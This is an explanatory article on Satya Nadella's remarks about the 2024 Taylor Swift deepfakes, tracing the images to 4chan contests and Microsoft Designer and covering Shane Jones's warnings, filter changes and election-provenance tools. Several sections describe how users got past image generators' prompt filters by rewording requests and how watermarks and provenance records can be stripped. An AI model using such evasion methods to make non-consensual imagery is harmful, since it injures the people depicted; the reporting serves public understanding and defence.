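# Satya Nadella on deepfakes after the January 2024 Taylor Swift images

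## What happened in January 2024, and what did Nadella say?

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift, made with AI, spread across X, formerly Twitter. That Friday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told NBC News that the situation was "alarming and terrible" and that "we have to act". The remark got attention partly because of the company he runs. 404 Media, in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, a free Microsoft tool.

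Nadella has led Microsoft since 2014. Under him, the company became a major investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and built OpenAI's models into its own products. One of these products was Designer, whose image generator in January 2024 ran on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had released the previous October. That same week, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*.

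A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. According to Quartz, the word dates to late 2017, when a Reddit user who went by that name began posting fake pornographic videos. Pornography has remained the main use. Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* cites researchers who estimated in 2021 that it made up 90 to 95% of all deepfakes online, most of them of women. The broader term for the harm is non-consensual intimate imagery, which covers real or fabricated sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent.

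### Image generators and their filters

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known ones are diffusion models, which are trained on a very large number of captioned pictures with random noise added and learn to remove the noise. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the prompt as a guide at every step, until the picture matches the description. The result can look like a photograph of something that never happened. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-made media, was 90% confident that diffusion models had produced the Swift images, according to an Associated Press story that NewsNation published as *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. The company did not try to find out whose model it was.

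A company that offers an image generator as an online service can filter both the prompts and the images. A prompt filter refuses a request before the model draws anything if the request contains, say, a sexual term or a celebrity's name. For example, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it declines requests for public figures by name, including Swift. An image filter checks the finished picture and withholds it if it seems to show nudity or violence.

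A prompt filter can miss a request that describes a forbidden scene in harmless words. An image filter works regardless of the wording, but it has to recognize what is in the picture, and an otherwise harmless picture may be abusive because of who is in it. Services therefore also watch for patterns of abuse across many requests and can block a user who keeps trying. Nadella calls all these measures together "guardrails."

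They work only where a company controls the service, and no company controls a model that someone runs on their own computer. *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (CJR, 2024) cited 404 Media's observation that anyone can easily download an image model and run it at home to make pornography of celebrities.

### The spread on X

The images began to spread widely on X on Wednesday 24 January. Reality Defender found at least a couple of dozen different ones. The most widely shared had a football theme (Swift was dating the Kansas City Chiefs player Travis Kelce), and some of them showed violence against her. Copies also reached Facebook and other sites.

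One post by a verified user stayed up for around 17 hours and drew 24,000 reposts and hundreds of thousands of likes and bookmarks, according to a Verge report that Platformer quotes. By the time X took it down, other accounts had copied the pictures. X also listed "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic in some regions, which directed people to them.

How many people saw the images is much less certain than the headlines suggest. Three totals went around:

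- 27 million views is the figure in NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X*. It covers images that one account posted, over the 19 hours before X suspended that account.
- 45 million is The Verge's figure, for the single post that stayed up for 17 hours. The Verge described it as "more than 45 million", reached before X suspended the user.
- 47 million comes from The New York Times and counts views of one image before the account's suspension, as Cohen reported in *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*, a Reuters story. It was in print by the afternoon of Friday 26 January, when it appeared in Washington Examiner's *White House ‘alarmed’ by Taylor Swift AI-generated sexually explicit images* (2024).

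The two higher figures are close enough that they probably describe the same post at slightly different times. The 27 million figure is harder to explain because it is much lower but covers a longer period. NBC's reporters may have looked at a different account or checked the count well before X acted.

None of these figures is a count of people. X's *About view counts* explains that every logged-in user who views a post adds to its count, including the author, and that someone who views it on the web and then on a phone counts twice. So 47 million views came from fewer than 47 million people, and the public numbers don't show how many fewer. A count for one post or account also understates the total views, because it leaves out copies posted by other users, which kept circulating after the suspension. The totals are good evidence that the images reached a huge audience while X was slow to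 act, but they are a poor measure of that audience's size.

Swift's fans responded faster than X did. They filled the platform with ordinary pictures of her under the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift, so that people searching for the fakes would find concert photographs, and they reported accounts that were sharing the fakes. On Thursday X suspended or restricted a number of the flagged accounts. Some fans credited their mass reporting, which is plausible, though X did not confirm it. Fortune (2024) pointed out that ordinary victims don't have a large group of fans to help them in this way.

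X first responded publicly early on Friday morning, when its safety account posted that staff were removing "all identified images" and acting against the accounts responsible. X then blocked searches for Swift's name. According to GigaLaw's *X Blocks Searches for Taylor Swift After Proliferation of Fake Graphic Images*, Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, was already answering questions about the block on Saturday 27 January, but Popular Science dates the block to Sunday. Benarroch called it temporary and said X was acting out of "an abundance of caution".

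X's block on searches for Swift's name was crude. On Monday a search for her name produced an error message, but PBS reported that putting the name in quotation marks still brought up posts, and journalists at The Verge could reach the fakes with a slight misspelling. The block also hid everything else about Swift, and Fortune objected that such a fix penalizes the victim. X lifted it on Monday evening, according to South China Morning Post's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches*.

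Several writers blamed the slow response on staff cuts. Since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, X had reportedly laid off around 80% of its trust and safety engineers, who build the systems for catching abusive posts. The cuts probably mattered, but nobody has shown how quickly the old team would have caught this post. X announced plans to hire a hundred full-time moderators.

At a White House briefing on Friday afternoon, a reporter asked how worried the administration was and whether it wanted Congress to make sharing such images a federal crime (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2024). Jean-Pierre repeatedly called the images alarming. She said that social media companies make their own decisions about content but have "an important role to play" in enforcing their own rules, and that lax enforcement falls mostly on women and girls. She listed what the administration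 had already done: an executive order on AI, a task force on online harassment, and a Justice Department helpline for survivors of image-based sexual abuse. She didn't address the question about a law until the reporter repeated it, when she said that "there should be legislation" but didn't name a bill.

Her emphasis was on the sites that spread the images. Nadella, on the same day, was speaking for a company that makes the tools.

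### The exchange with Lester Holt

Lester Holt, the anchor of *NBC Nightly News*, recorded his interview with Nadella on Friday 26 January for broadcast on Tuesday 30 January. NBC released a written excerpt before the broadcast, and GeekWire, a technology news site, published it. The excerpt consists of one question, one follow-up and Nadella's replies.

Holt began by saying that the internet was "exploding" with fake explicit images of Swift. He asked what this showed about the technology, and whether anyone could ever "get the toothpaste back in the tube". The second question is serious because people can easily run an image model at home. A company can quickly change its own service, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

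Nadella said he had two things to say and started with "our responsibility", which he described as all the guardrails "that we need to place around the technology" so that it produces more safe content. He said there was "a lot to be done and a lot being done there", but gave no example of either. This part of his answer bears most directly on Microsoft, since only Microsoft can put filters on its own products, but "our" could mean his company or the AI industry in general.

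He then turned to society more broadly and spoke of "convergence on certain norms", but he did not say which norms or who had yet to accept them. X's rules already prohibited non-consensual nude images, and Microsoft's policies already prohibited "non-consensual intimate content", so the two companies agreed on that point. Enforcement had failed in January, and Nadella went on to discuss it. He argued that if law, law enforcement and tech platforms "can come together", then "we can govern a lot more than we think". This optimistic answer is as close as he came to answering Holt about the toothpaste, and it makes control a joint project in which Microsoft is one of many participants.

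Holt returned to the pictures and asked whether "these Taylor Swift images" set off an alarm bell. Nadella interrupted with "Absolutely". Finishing his question, Holt said that Microsoft had a corporate responsibility, and that other players in the field "may not have that same benefit".

Nadella's answer to that follow-up made the headlines. He said that "absolutely this is alarming and terrible", and that therefore "we have to act". He was very likely echoing Holt's alarm bell when he said "alarming", but "terrible" was his own word.

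Although Holt had singled out Microsoft, Nadella answered for "all of us in the tech platform", whatever a company's position on any particular issue. He said everyone benefits when the online world is safe, and nobody would want one that was unsafe for "content creators and content consumers". A phrase from a live conversation shouldn't be given too much weight, but this one leaves out the person a deepfake harms most, who is the person depicted in it. Swift had neither created the images nor gone looking for them. Nadella finished by saying that "it behooves us to move fast on this", but he gave no date or specific steps.

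Press summaries made Nadella's remarks sound firmer than they were. Fortune wrote that he had told NBC it was the company's responsibility to "move fast" on fixing the images and the issues they raised. In the transcript, he used "responsibility" when talking about guardrails, and "move fast" at the end of his reply to the follow-up question, where "us" most naturally means the tech platforms together. The Associated Press similarly joined his remark about the work still to be done on safeguards to the line about moving fast. Both reports used his real words but didn't show how far apart he said them.

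GeekWire also noted that it was not entirely clear from the partial transcript whether Nadella was reacting to the Swift images and Microsoft's responsibility in that case, to deepfakes in general with Swift as the example, or to both. Holt had named the Swift images a moment earlier, so "this" in "this is alarming and terrible" most likely refers to them. "We have to act" is less clearly about them, because the next sentence is about the whole industry and the safety of the online world. Nadella was probably condemning these particular images and then calling for action on the general problem.

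On that reading, Nadella accepted no specific responsibility for the Swift images on Microsoft's behalf, and in the excerpt Holt did not ask him to. Holt referred to Microsoft there as a large company with obligations, not as the possible source of the pictures, and neither man mentioned Designer. GeekWire put the reports about Designer next to the transcript. The excerpt is only part of a longer conversation, which also covered deepfakes and the coming presidential election, as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says there's 'enough technology' to protect the US*, so Holt could have raised Designer outside the excerpt.

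## Were the images made with Microsoft's tool, and what did Microsoft fix?

Designer probably produced at least some of the Swift images, but nobody has proved it. Reporters and researchers worked out where the pictures had appeared and which tools people there were using. None of them published a server log, file record or admission linking a particular picture to a particular generator.

### The trail from 4chan to X

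Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole of 404 Media were the first to link the images to Microsoft, on Thursday 25 January. In a passage that Platformer quotes, they wrote that they had seen "the exact same images" in a Telegram group a day before the pictures spread widely on X. The group was for sharing abusive images of women, and its members used at least one Microsoft image generator. Once the pictures had spread on X, members joked that the attention might get the group shut down.

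People who use Designer may well use other generators too, so their use of it doesn't establish that it made these particular pictures. Some outlets drew that conclusion without saying it was an inference. Platformer wrote that Designer had created the images, and VentureBeat wrote that 404 Media had traced them to it. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) was more skeptical. It pointed out that other outlets were repeating the claim about the Telegram group without confirming it, and it doubted that the images began on 4chan because SiliconANGLE could find nobody there taking credit.

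In early February, Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, resolved most of the doubt about 4chan's role. Its researchers found a thread there encouraging people to get past image generators' filters, with the message "Good luck, be creative," according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). Users had been holding daily contests like this for weeks to make sexual pictures of famous women. Swift was not their most frequent target. The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024), a Bloomberg story, names Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande and Emma Watson among the other targets.

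Contestants in the thread targeted several image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and two free Microsoft tools, Designer and Bing Image Creator. All three used OpenAI's image technology. A Microsoft product is therefore a strong candidate, though the contestants may have used other generators too.

Ben Decker, who founded the threat intelligence company Memetica, told the Associated Press, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches*, that people on anonymous message boards were discussing how to get around moderation, "especially" in Designer. He also said that one of the pictures that went viral was online by 6 January, the date Graphika gave for the first sexually explicit AI image of Swift in the 4chan thread.

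The later dates are harder to reconcile. Graphika reported that the images reached Telegram around 17 January and X a day later. 404 Media also described a one-day gap, but between a Telegram post and the images' wide spread on X on 24 January. Both can be right if Graphika dated the first appearance of any of the images and 404 Media dated the batch that went viral. According to the Daily Mail, a website known for sexualized pictures of celebrities had already posted the images on 15 January. That fits NBC New York's description of a watermark from a site that had published fake celebrity nudes for years. Such a watermark shows that a copy passed through the site, but it doesn't identify the tool that generated the image.

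Graphika's timeline weakens part of 404 Media's case. If the pictures were already more than a week old when they reached Telegram, the tools the Telegram group liked are weaker evidence of how someone made them. But the 4chan thread and Decker's account of the message boards separately link the pictures to Microsoft. I think Designer is still the most likely single source, with better than even odds but well short of certainty.

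### What OpenAI and Microsoft said

OpenAI denied that the images came from its services. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reported that the denial covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's application programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. The New York Times reported the denial more broadly, as covering OpenAI's "tools".

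Neither version of the denial clearly covers Designer, which used OpenAI's model but was a Microsoft product with Microsoft's filters. OpenAI could check its own records, but it gave no sign of having checked Microsoft's. If the denial is correct, it rules out ChatGPT but leaves Designer, Bing Image Creator, and every generator unrelated to either company as possible sources.

Microsoft did not deny involvement outright. On Friday 26 January, the day Nadella spoke to NBC, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was "investigating these reports". In a statement from the same week, Microsoft said it was investigating "out of extreme caution" and had already strengthened its safety systems. GeekWire quoted the statement and noted that the origin of the images was unclear.

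Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* included a fuller statement from Microsoft. The company said it had been unable to reproduce the images with its tools. It said its filters for explicit content had been running and "we have found no evidence that they were bypassed so far", but it had strengthened its text filtering anyway. According to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, the investigation could not confirm whether the pictures on X had come from Designer. Microsoft said on Monday 29 January that it was "continuing to investigate", and said so again after Graphika's report. It has not announced a result.

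Microsoft's failure to reproduce the images is weak evidence that its tool didn't make them. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so even the right prompt usually gives a different picture each time, and Microsoft did not say which prompts it had tried or whether it tried them before or after changing the filters. The statement about bypassing is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a filter can miss a harmful picture while working as designed, and people may disagree about whether that counts as a bypass. Microsoft's usage records, if it had kept them, would have been much better evidence, but the company did not say whether it had searched them for the pictures.

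### The January changes to Designer

The evidence that Designer had a weakness is stronger than the evidence that the Swift images were made by exploiting it. 404 Media reported that users had been making sexualized pictures of celebrities with Designer by wording their requests to get past its text filter. When 404 Media checked again on Monday 29 January, the methods it knew of had stopped working. Platformer had reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story starting to get attention, so the company probably made the changes in stages.

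Microsoft described changes only to its prompt filtering, and did not announce a new image filter or any change to the model. It quickly blocked a known way around the filter, but people who treat filters as a game will look for another. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said the 4chan users saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle". The Star reported that people were still requesting Swift deepfakes, at least one of them violent, on 30 January, though requests on a message board don't show that Designer would still have fulfilled them. 404 Media's reporters predicted in *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* that such images of celebrities and private people would not stop "until something far worse happens".

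Microsoft had also had a public warning about this same message board more than three months before the Swift images spread. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reported in early October that 4chan users were making photorealistic antisemitic pictures with Bing Image Creator, and that people on several far-right forums were sharing strategies. Many of the habits were the same in both cases, though the subject was different.

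According to VentureBeat's summary, Neil Turkewitz, a former executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, objected that the changes were designed to stop deepfakes of celebrities and might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. A filter that blocks names protects famous people better because nobody can list everyone else. This gap matters less for a pure text-to-image generator, which can draw Swift because it learned from many captioned pictures of her but has usually learned nothing about a private person's face. The objection is much stronger when a tool lets users upload and edit a photograph, because the user then supplies the face and doesn't need to type a name.

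### Shane Jones's warnings

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had been warning the company about DALL-E 3 for almost two months when the Swift images went viral. He did not work on the image generator, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He tested it in his spare time by red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weak points.

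Jones told GeekWire that on 1 December 2023 he reported a way around some of the model's guardrails to his managers, who told him to report it to Microsoft's internal security incident system. The person who handled that report replied the same day that the problem didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, suggested that he submit feedback on OpenAI's website, and closed the case. Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply.

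On 14 December Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He told his managers about the letter because Microsoft had an observer on that board. His manager soon told him that the legal department wanted it deleted immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted the letter. He says he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the following month but never received them.

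On 30 January, the day NBC broadcast Nadella's interview, Jones wrote to Washington state's two senators, a congressman and the state's attorney general. He called the Swift images "an example of the type of abuse I was concerned about" and said Microsoft had known of the weaknesses. Jones had been right to worry about the filters, but the LinkedIn letter he attached only partly supports his account. In it he warned about "disturbing, violent images" and their effect on children and on people who had lived through violence. He didn't mention sexual pictures of real people.

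Microsoft and OpenAI both rejected Jones's technical claim. Microsoft said it had investigated and found that his methods did not get past the filters on its image products. OpenAI said it had looked into the report as soon as it arrived and reached the same conclusion about its own systems. Jones had written on 14 December that the flaw was still unfixed that morning. None of the three published the technique, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

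The dispute over procedure is easier to judge. Microsoft said it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones answered that he had used them, and quoted the message closing his case. Microsoft then added that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because the problem was in an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had passed on his feedback. This addition is largely consistent with his account, and shows how a complaint about a model could go unresolved between the company that made it and the company offering it to the public.

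On 14 February Jones posted in an internal forum for communicating with senior leaders that his employer, Microsoft, should temporarily withdraw Copilot Designer, the image generator that accompanied its chatbot, Copilot. "I'll repeat Satya's words here," he wrote, "we have to act." He said that the post got more than 70,000 views. He later attached the text to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his letter to Microsoft's board.

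By then Jones had moved on from the problem of people trying to get around the filters. He complained that Copilot Designer added sexualized women to pictures when users hadn't asked for them, for example in scenes of a road accident. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in October 2023, in its document on DALL-E 3's risks. Jones also found that the tool readily drew teenagers with assault rifles, though he credited it with catching most pictures with widespread gun violence and blood. Filters that check prompts for bad intent don't stop a harmless prompt from producing a harmful picture, which is why he wanted the product taken off the market and not just more words blocked.

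On 6 March Jones wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He asked the board for independent investigations into the deletion of his LinkedIn letter and into the marketing of AI products without disclosure of known risks. He also asked for a review of how Microsoft handled reports like his. He wrote that messages to its Office of Responsible AI went to five employees and had no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer, he wrote, had told him that complaints about the product sent to that office did not reach the leader's team. Jones told the FTC that Microsoft had refused even to add warnings or to change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone".

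Other people got similar results. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* reported that CNBC had replicated some of the troubling pictures, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* described offensive images from its own tests. These results support his broader complaint about the product but don't show whether his December technique worked. The Decoder also noted that the artist Josh McDuffie had shown in late December 2023 that he could get gory pictures of well-known politicians past Microsoft's safeguards. McDuffie said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer.

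Jones also told the Associated Press that people making images in ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results, because Microsoft and OpenAI put different safeguards around the same model (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If so, OpenAI could truthfully say that ChatGPT had not made the Swift images even if its model, inside a Microsoft product, had.

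Microsoft changed Copilot Designer within days of the March letters. By 8 March the tool was blocking several prompts Jones had highlighted, including terms from the abortion debate and requests for children playing with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still generated images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft told CNBC that it constantly monitors and adjusts its filters. Given the timing, the publicity very likely prompted these blocks, which again targeted the wording of prompts.

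The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter but declined to say more. Jones had also met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee in February. Neither the committee, the FTC nor Microsoft's board is known to have opened an investigation in response to his formal complaints.

### Microsoft's image tools in 2026

Microsoft now relies much less on OpenAI for image generation. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025) still listed DALL-E 3 as one of three models available in Bing Image Creator. In March 2026 the company began putting its own second-generation model into Copilot and Bing, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). That summer, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* described Bing Image Creator as "100% in-house by default".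 In November, gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026) reported that Microsoft had announced MAI Image 2.7. If an employee now had a complaint like Jones's about the default model, Microsoft could no longer send them to OpenAI.

The newer tools also edit pictures that users supply. Microsoft (2026) advertises that business customers can give MAI-Image-2.6 up to five reference images. Copilot users can upload photographs too. For *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, published by 404 Media, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents that show users asking Copilot to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge her breasts or put her in a sexual position. At least hundreds of contractors review samples of users' image edits, and many of the requests are sexual. One worker told Cox that "faces are always uncensored" and described many of the prompts as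 "dubiously consensual".

Microsoft hires these contractors to judge quality, not to decide whether Copilot should have accepted a request. According to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026), a reviewer typically sees the original photograph, the request and two edited versions, and picks the version that follows the request better. One contractor complained about having to focus on "what model generated the appropriate bust size", which suggests that Copilot carried out at least some of these edits. The documents don't show how often Copilot refuses or how explicit the results get, so they are not evidence that it would produce pictures like the ones of Swift. They show people using a Microsoft tool to sexualize photographs of women who aren't famous, which is the gap that Turkewitz complained about in 2024.

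## What did Nadella say about deepfakes and elections, and did it hold up?

Nadella was more confident about elections than about the Swift images. According to Windows Central, he said in the same NBC interview that there was enough technology to protect the 2024 US presidential election from deepfakes and disinformation. He had made a more careful version of this claim in London less than two weeks earlier, and that version has held up better.

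### London and Davos

Verdict reported that Nadella spoke at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, on 15 January 2024. The chair asked about AI's effect on that year's elections. According to Chatham House's transcript, Nadella said there was "no question" that deepfakes could accelerate election interference. He added that interference and disinformation had existed before generative AI, and that people should apply what they had learned from earlier elections. He also said there were some "decent technical solutions".

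He then named a second requirement, which Verdict's report left out: "there should be real control over distribution". He argued that anybody can write anything in a word processor, so society can only control how the information spreads. This argument suits Microsoft, which sells a word processor and owns no social network as large as Facebook. It is weaker for image generators, because a word processor doesn't compose the text, while an online image generator makes the picture and can block the request. But he had a point about elections, since a fake that hardly anyone sees can't mislead many voters.

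In Davos the next day, Brad Stone of Bloomberg asked him about the year's elections. Nadella replied that "it's not like this is the first election" in which disinformation would be a real challenge. The Bloomberg story, which TechCentral ran, said he "somewhat downplayed the risks". His full answer was less dismissive. He called the integrity of elections a fundamental challenge and said that "content ids" would help Microsoft "at least vouch for the veracity of any content out there", according to a machine-made transcript of *Bloomberg Talks*.

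Nadella also discussed deepfakes with Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. According to the Forum's transcript, Nadella listed bioterrorism and the effect of deepfakes on democracy among the "here and now" risks of AI. He wanted rules for how people use AI and for the "dissemination of information". He told Schwab that "nothing can outstrip our ability to govern it", which is close to what he told Holt about governing "a lot more than we think".

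Other AI leaders in Davos that week were less relaxed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that disinformation was an old problem but said, "I don't think this will be the same as before," and "our mind is not at ease". He warned against fighting the last war. He and Nadella disagreed mainly about how much people could learn from earlier elections. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates predicted that AI would make the "bad guys" more productive. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, thought social media was a bigger risk to democracy than AI and blamed regulators for not doing their job. Nadella had made a similar point about distribution in London.

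Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the technical side more precisely than Nadella did. In Business Today's *Microsoft's Brad Smith shares insights on AI and misinformation challenges* (2024), he said that watermarking and the standards for it already existed and "now we have to commit to use it". He also wanted platforms to agree in advance on how to respond to a deepfake of a candidate, and more public education. He said deepfakes had failed in Taiwan's recent election because the public was prepared, though he based this on the impression of Microsoft's team there rather than on a study.

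Nadella had been making a similar case since at least November 2023. PWS's *Microsoft CEO calls for collective governance of AI, citing electoral interference concerns* summarizes an interview he gave to Nikkei Asia that month. He said that all of society, not just companies, should be involved in governing AI, and he mentioned a watermarking system Microsoft was developing to identify AI-processed images.

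### What "enough technology" could mean

The exact wording of the NBC claim is uncertain because Windows Central paraphrased the exchange and quoted only the words "enough technology", in its headline. The tools Nadella named were watermarking, deepfake detection and content IDs. By "content IDs" he most likely meant Content Credentials, the signed records that Microsoft was starting to attach to pictures.

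He may have meant only that the tools existed, which was true and roughly what he had said in London. Windows Central understood him to mean that the tools would protect the election. That is a much stronger claim, because a label helps voters only if the picture's maker attaches it, the platform keeps it and the voter notices it.

### How the tools work, and how they fail

A **watermark** is a faint pattern in the picture itself. The image generator uses a secret key to change many pixels by amounts too small to see. A program with the same key can then check whether the pixels fit the pattern more closely than chance would explain. The pattern is spread across the picture, so it can survive some cropping and compression, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with a second image model can destroy it. Someone running an open model at home can also turn off the step that adds the watermark.

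A **signed provenance record** is stored in the picture's file as metadata, or information kept alongside the image. The main standard is C2PA, named after a coalition that Microsoft helped to found. The software that makes the picture computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes. It puts the hash into a record that can also give the date, the tool and whether AI was involved, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If either check fails, someone has changed the picture or the record.

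Such a record is hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website may discard it when a user uploads the picture. A picture without a record could therefore be a deepfake or an ordinary photograph from an older camera. Even an intact record shows only where a file came from, not whether the caption describes the scene accurately, so "veracity" was too strong a word for what content IDs can establish.

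Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) acknowledged that people can strip these records out and suggested two backups. One is an invisible watermark. The other is a database of picture fingerprints, which lets someone who finds a stripped copy look up the original record. To be useful, a fingerprint has to tolerate small changes, so it will sometimes miss an altered copy or match the wrong picture. It also can't help with a picture that nobody registered.

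A **detector** is a model trained on many real and AI-made examples to score how likely a new one is to be fake. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the picture. Detectors tend to do worse on output from generators they haven't seen and on blurry or compressed copies. False alarms are also a serious problem when fakes are rare. Suppose one political picture in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine pictures. Out of a million pictures, it would flag 950 fakes and 49,950 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A journalist checking one suspicious video can tolerate that error rate much more easily than a platform scanning everything.

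Watermarks and signed records work best when people want to be honest about their pictures. Someone who wants to deceive voters will try to avoid both, leaving only the detector to identify the fake.

### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, three weeks after Nadella recorded the NBC interview, 20 technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, announced a joint pledge at the Munich Security Conference. The text of the pledge is the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The number of signatories later grew to 27.

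The accord defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or other important people in an election, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. The definition doesn't include written text, and the accord doesn't cover models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

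The companies made eight commitments, to last through 2024:

- develop tools such as watermarks, signed records and detectors
- assess their own models for election risks
- seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms
- seek to respond to it appropriately, while protecting satire and other political expression
- share tools and warning signs with each other
- tell the public what they are doing
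- keep talking to civil society groups and academics
- support public education

Much of the accord's wording is soft. The companies promised, for example, to be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-made content "as appropriate". The accord set no penalties and named no auditor. It also stated that no solution or combination of solutions, including watermarks, metadata and detectors, "can fully mitigate risks" from this content. That statement is compatible with Nadella's remark in London but hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of what he told NBC, although "enough" need not mean perfect.

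Microsoft's own promises were more specific. It said it would remove content covered by the accord from LinkedIn and its gaming network, publish a policy, set up an appeals process and release an annual transparency report. Political candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on a new web page, and Microsoft would offer campaigns a service for signing their own pictures and recordings. To show how cheap deepfakes had become, it described an experiment in which its staff spent less than $20 on computing to make convincing videos of one of its executives giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, languages he doesn't speak.

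### Did the tools work?

CyberScoop reported that three months after Munich, policymakers and researchers were already complaining that they had not seen enough concrete action. That May, Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories to ask what they had done.

Microsoft (2024) replied that it now attached Content Credentials to every image from Designer, Bing Image Creator and Copilot, and to those from the service it sold to businesses, which the accord did not require. LinkedIn had begun to label pictures and videos that carried these credentials. US and EU campaigns could try the tool for signing their own material. Microsoft expected to have trained nearly a thousand people from parties and campaigns by the US election. It was also giving software, staff and data to TrueMedia, a nonprofit that let journalists and officials check suspicious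 pictures and videos for free.

The most thorough review of the accord is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. It covers three opportunities the companies had to report on their work: Warner's letter, a progress update on the accord's website and a direct request from the Brennan Center. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed an average of about two thirds of the commitments. Microsoft was one of six that responded every time.

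This is a good record on disclosure, but much weaker evidence that voters were protected. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' statements without checking them, and the accord had no agreed measures of success. Attaching a record to every Designer picture shows that Microsoft deployed the technology, but showing that it protected voters would require finding out how often people saw those records on pictures that might otherwise have fooled them. TrueMedia shut down in January 2025 and released its technology for anyone to use, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

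None of Nadella's three tools addresses false answers from Microsoft's own chatbot. In 2023 researchers found that Copilot, then called Bing Chat, was giving false information about upcoming elections, including those in Germany and Switzerland. Windows Central reported that the researchers called the problem systemic. A watermark would show only that AI wrote the answer, which the user already knows. The accord didn't cover such answers, since they are text and nobody intended to deceive. Microsoft told Warner that it was working with US state election directors to show official sites to people who searched Bing for voting information. This probably helped those people, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot's answers improved.

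Two well-known fakes from 2024 show how little the tools could do. The first came just before the NBC interview. Days before the New Hampshire primary on 23 January, voters got phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote. A phone call can't display a provenance record, and the person answering has no tool for detecting a fake. The case was handled through ordinary law enforcement, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls in the US, fined the person responsible $6 million.

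The second involved Swift again. On 18 August 2024 Donald Trump posted pictures on his platform, Truth Social, suggesting that she and her fans supported him. One showed her in front of an American flag with the caption "Taylor wants you to vote for Donald Trump." Others showed women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. The Knight Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, found that many of the T-shirt pictures were AI-made and that a set of them carried a "satire" label. Two pictures in the post showed a real Trump supporter. It was unclear whether AI or ordinary editing software had produced the picture of Swift.

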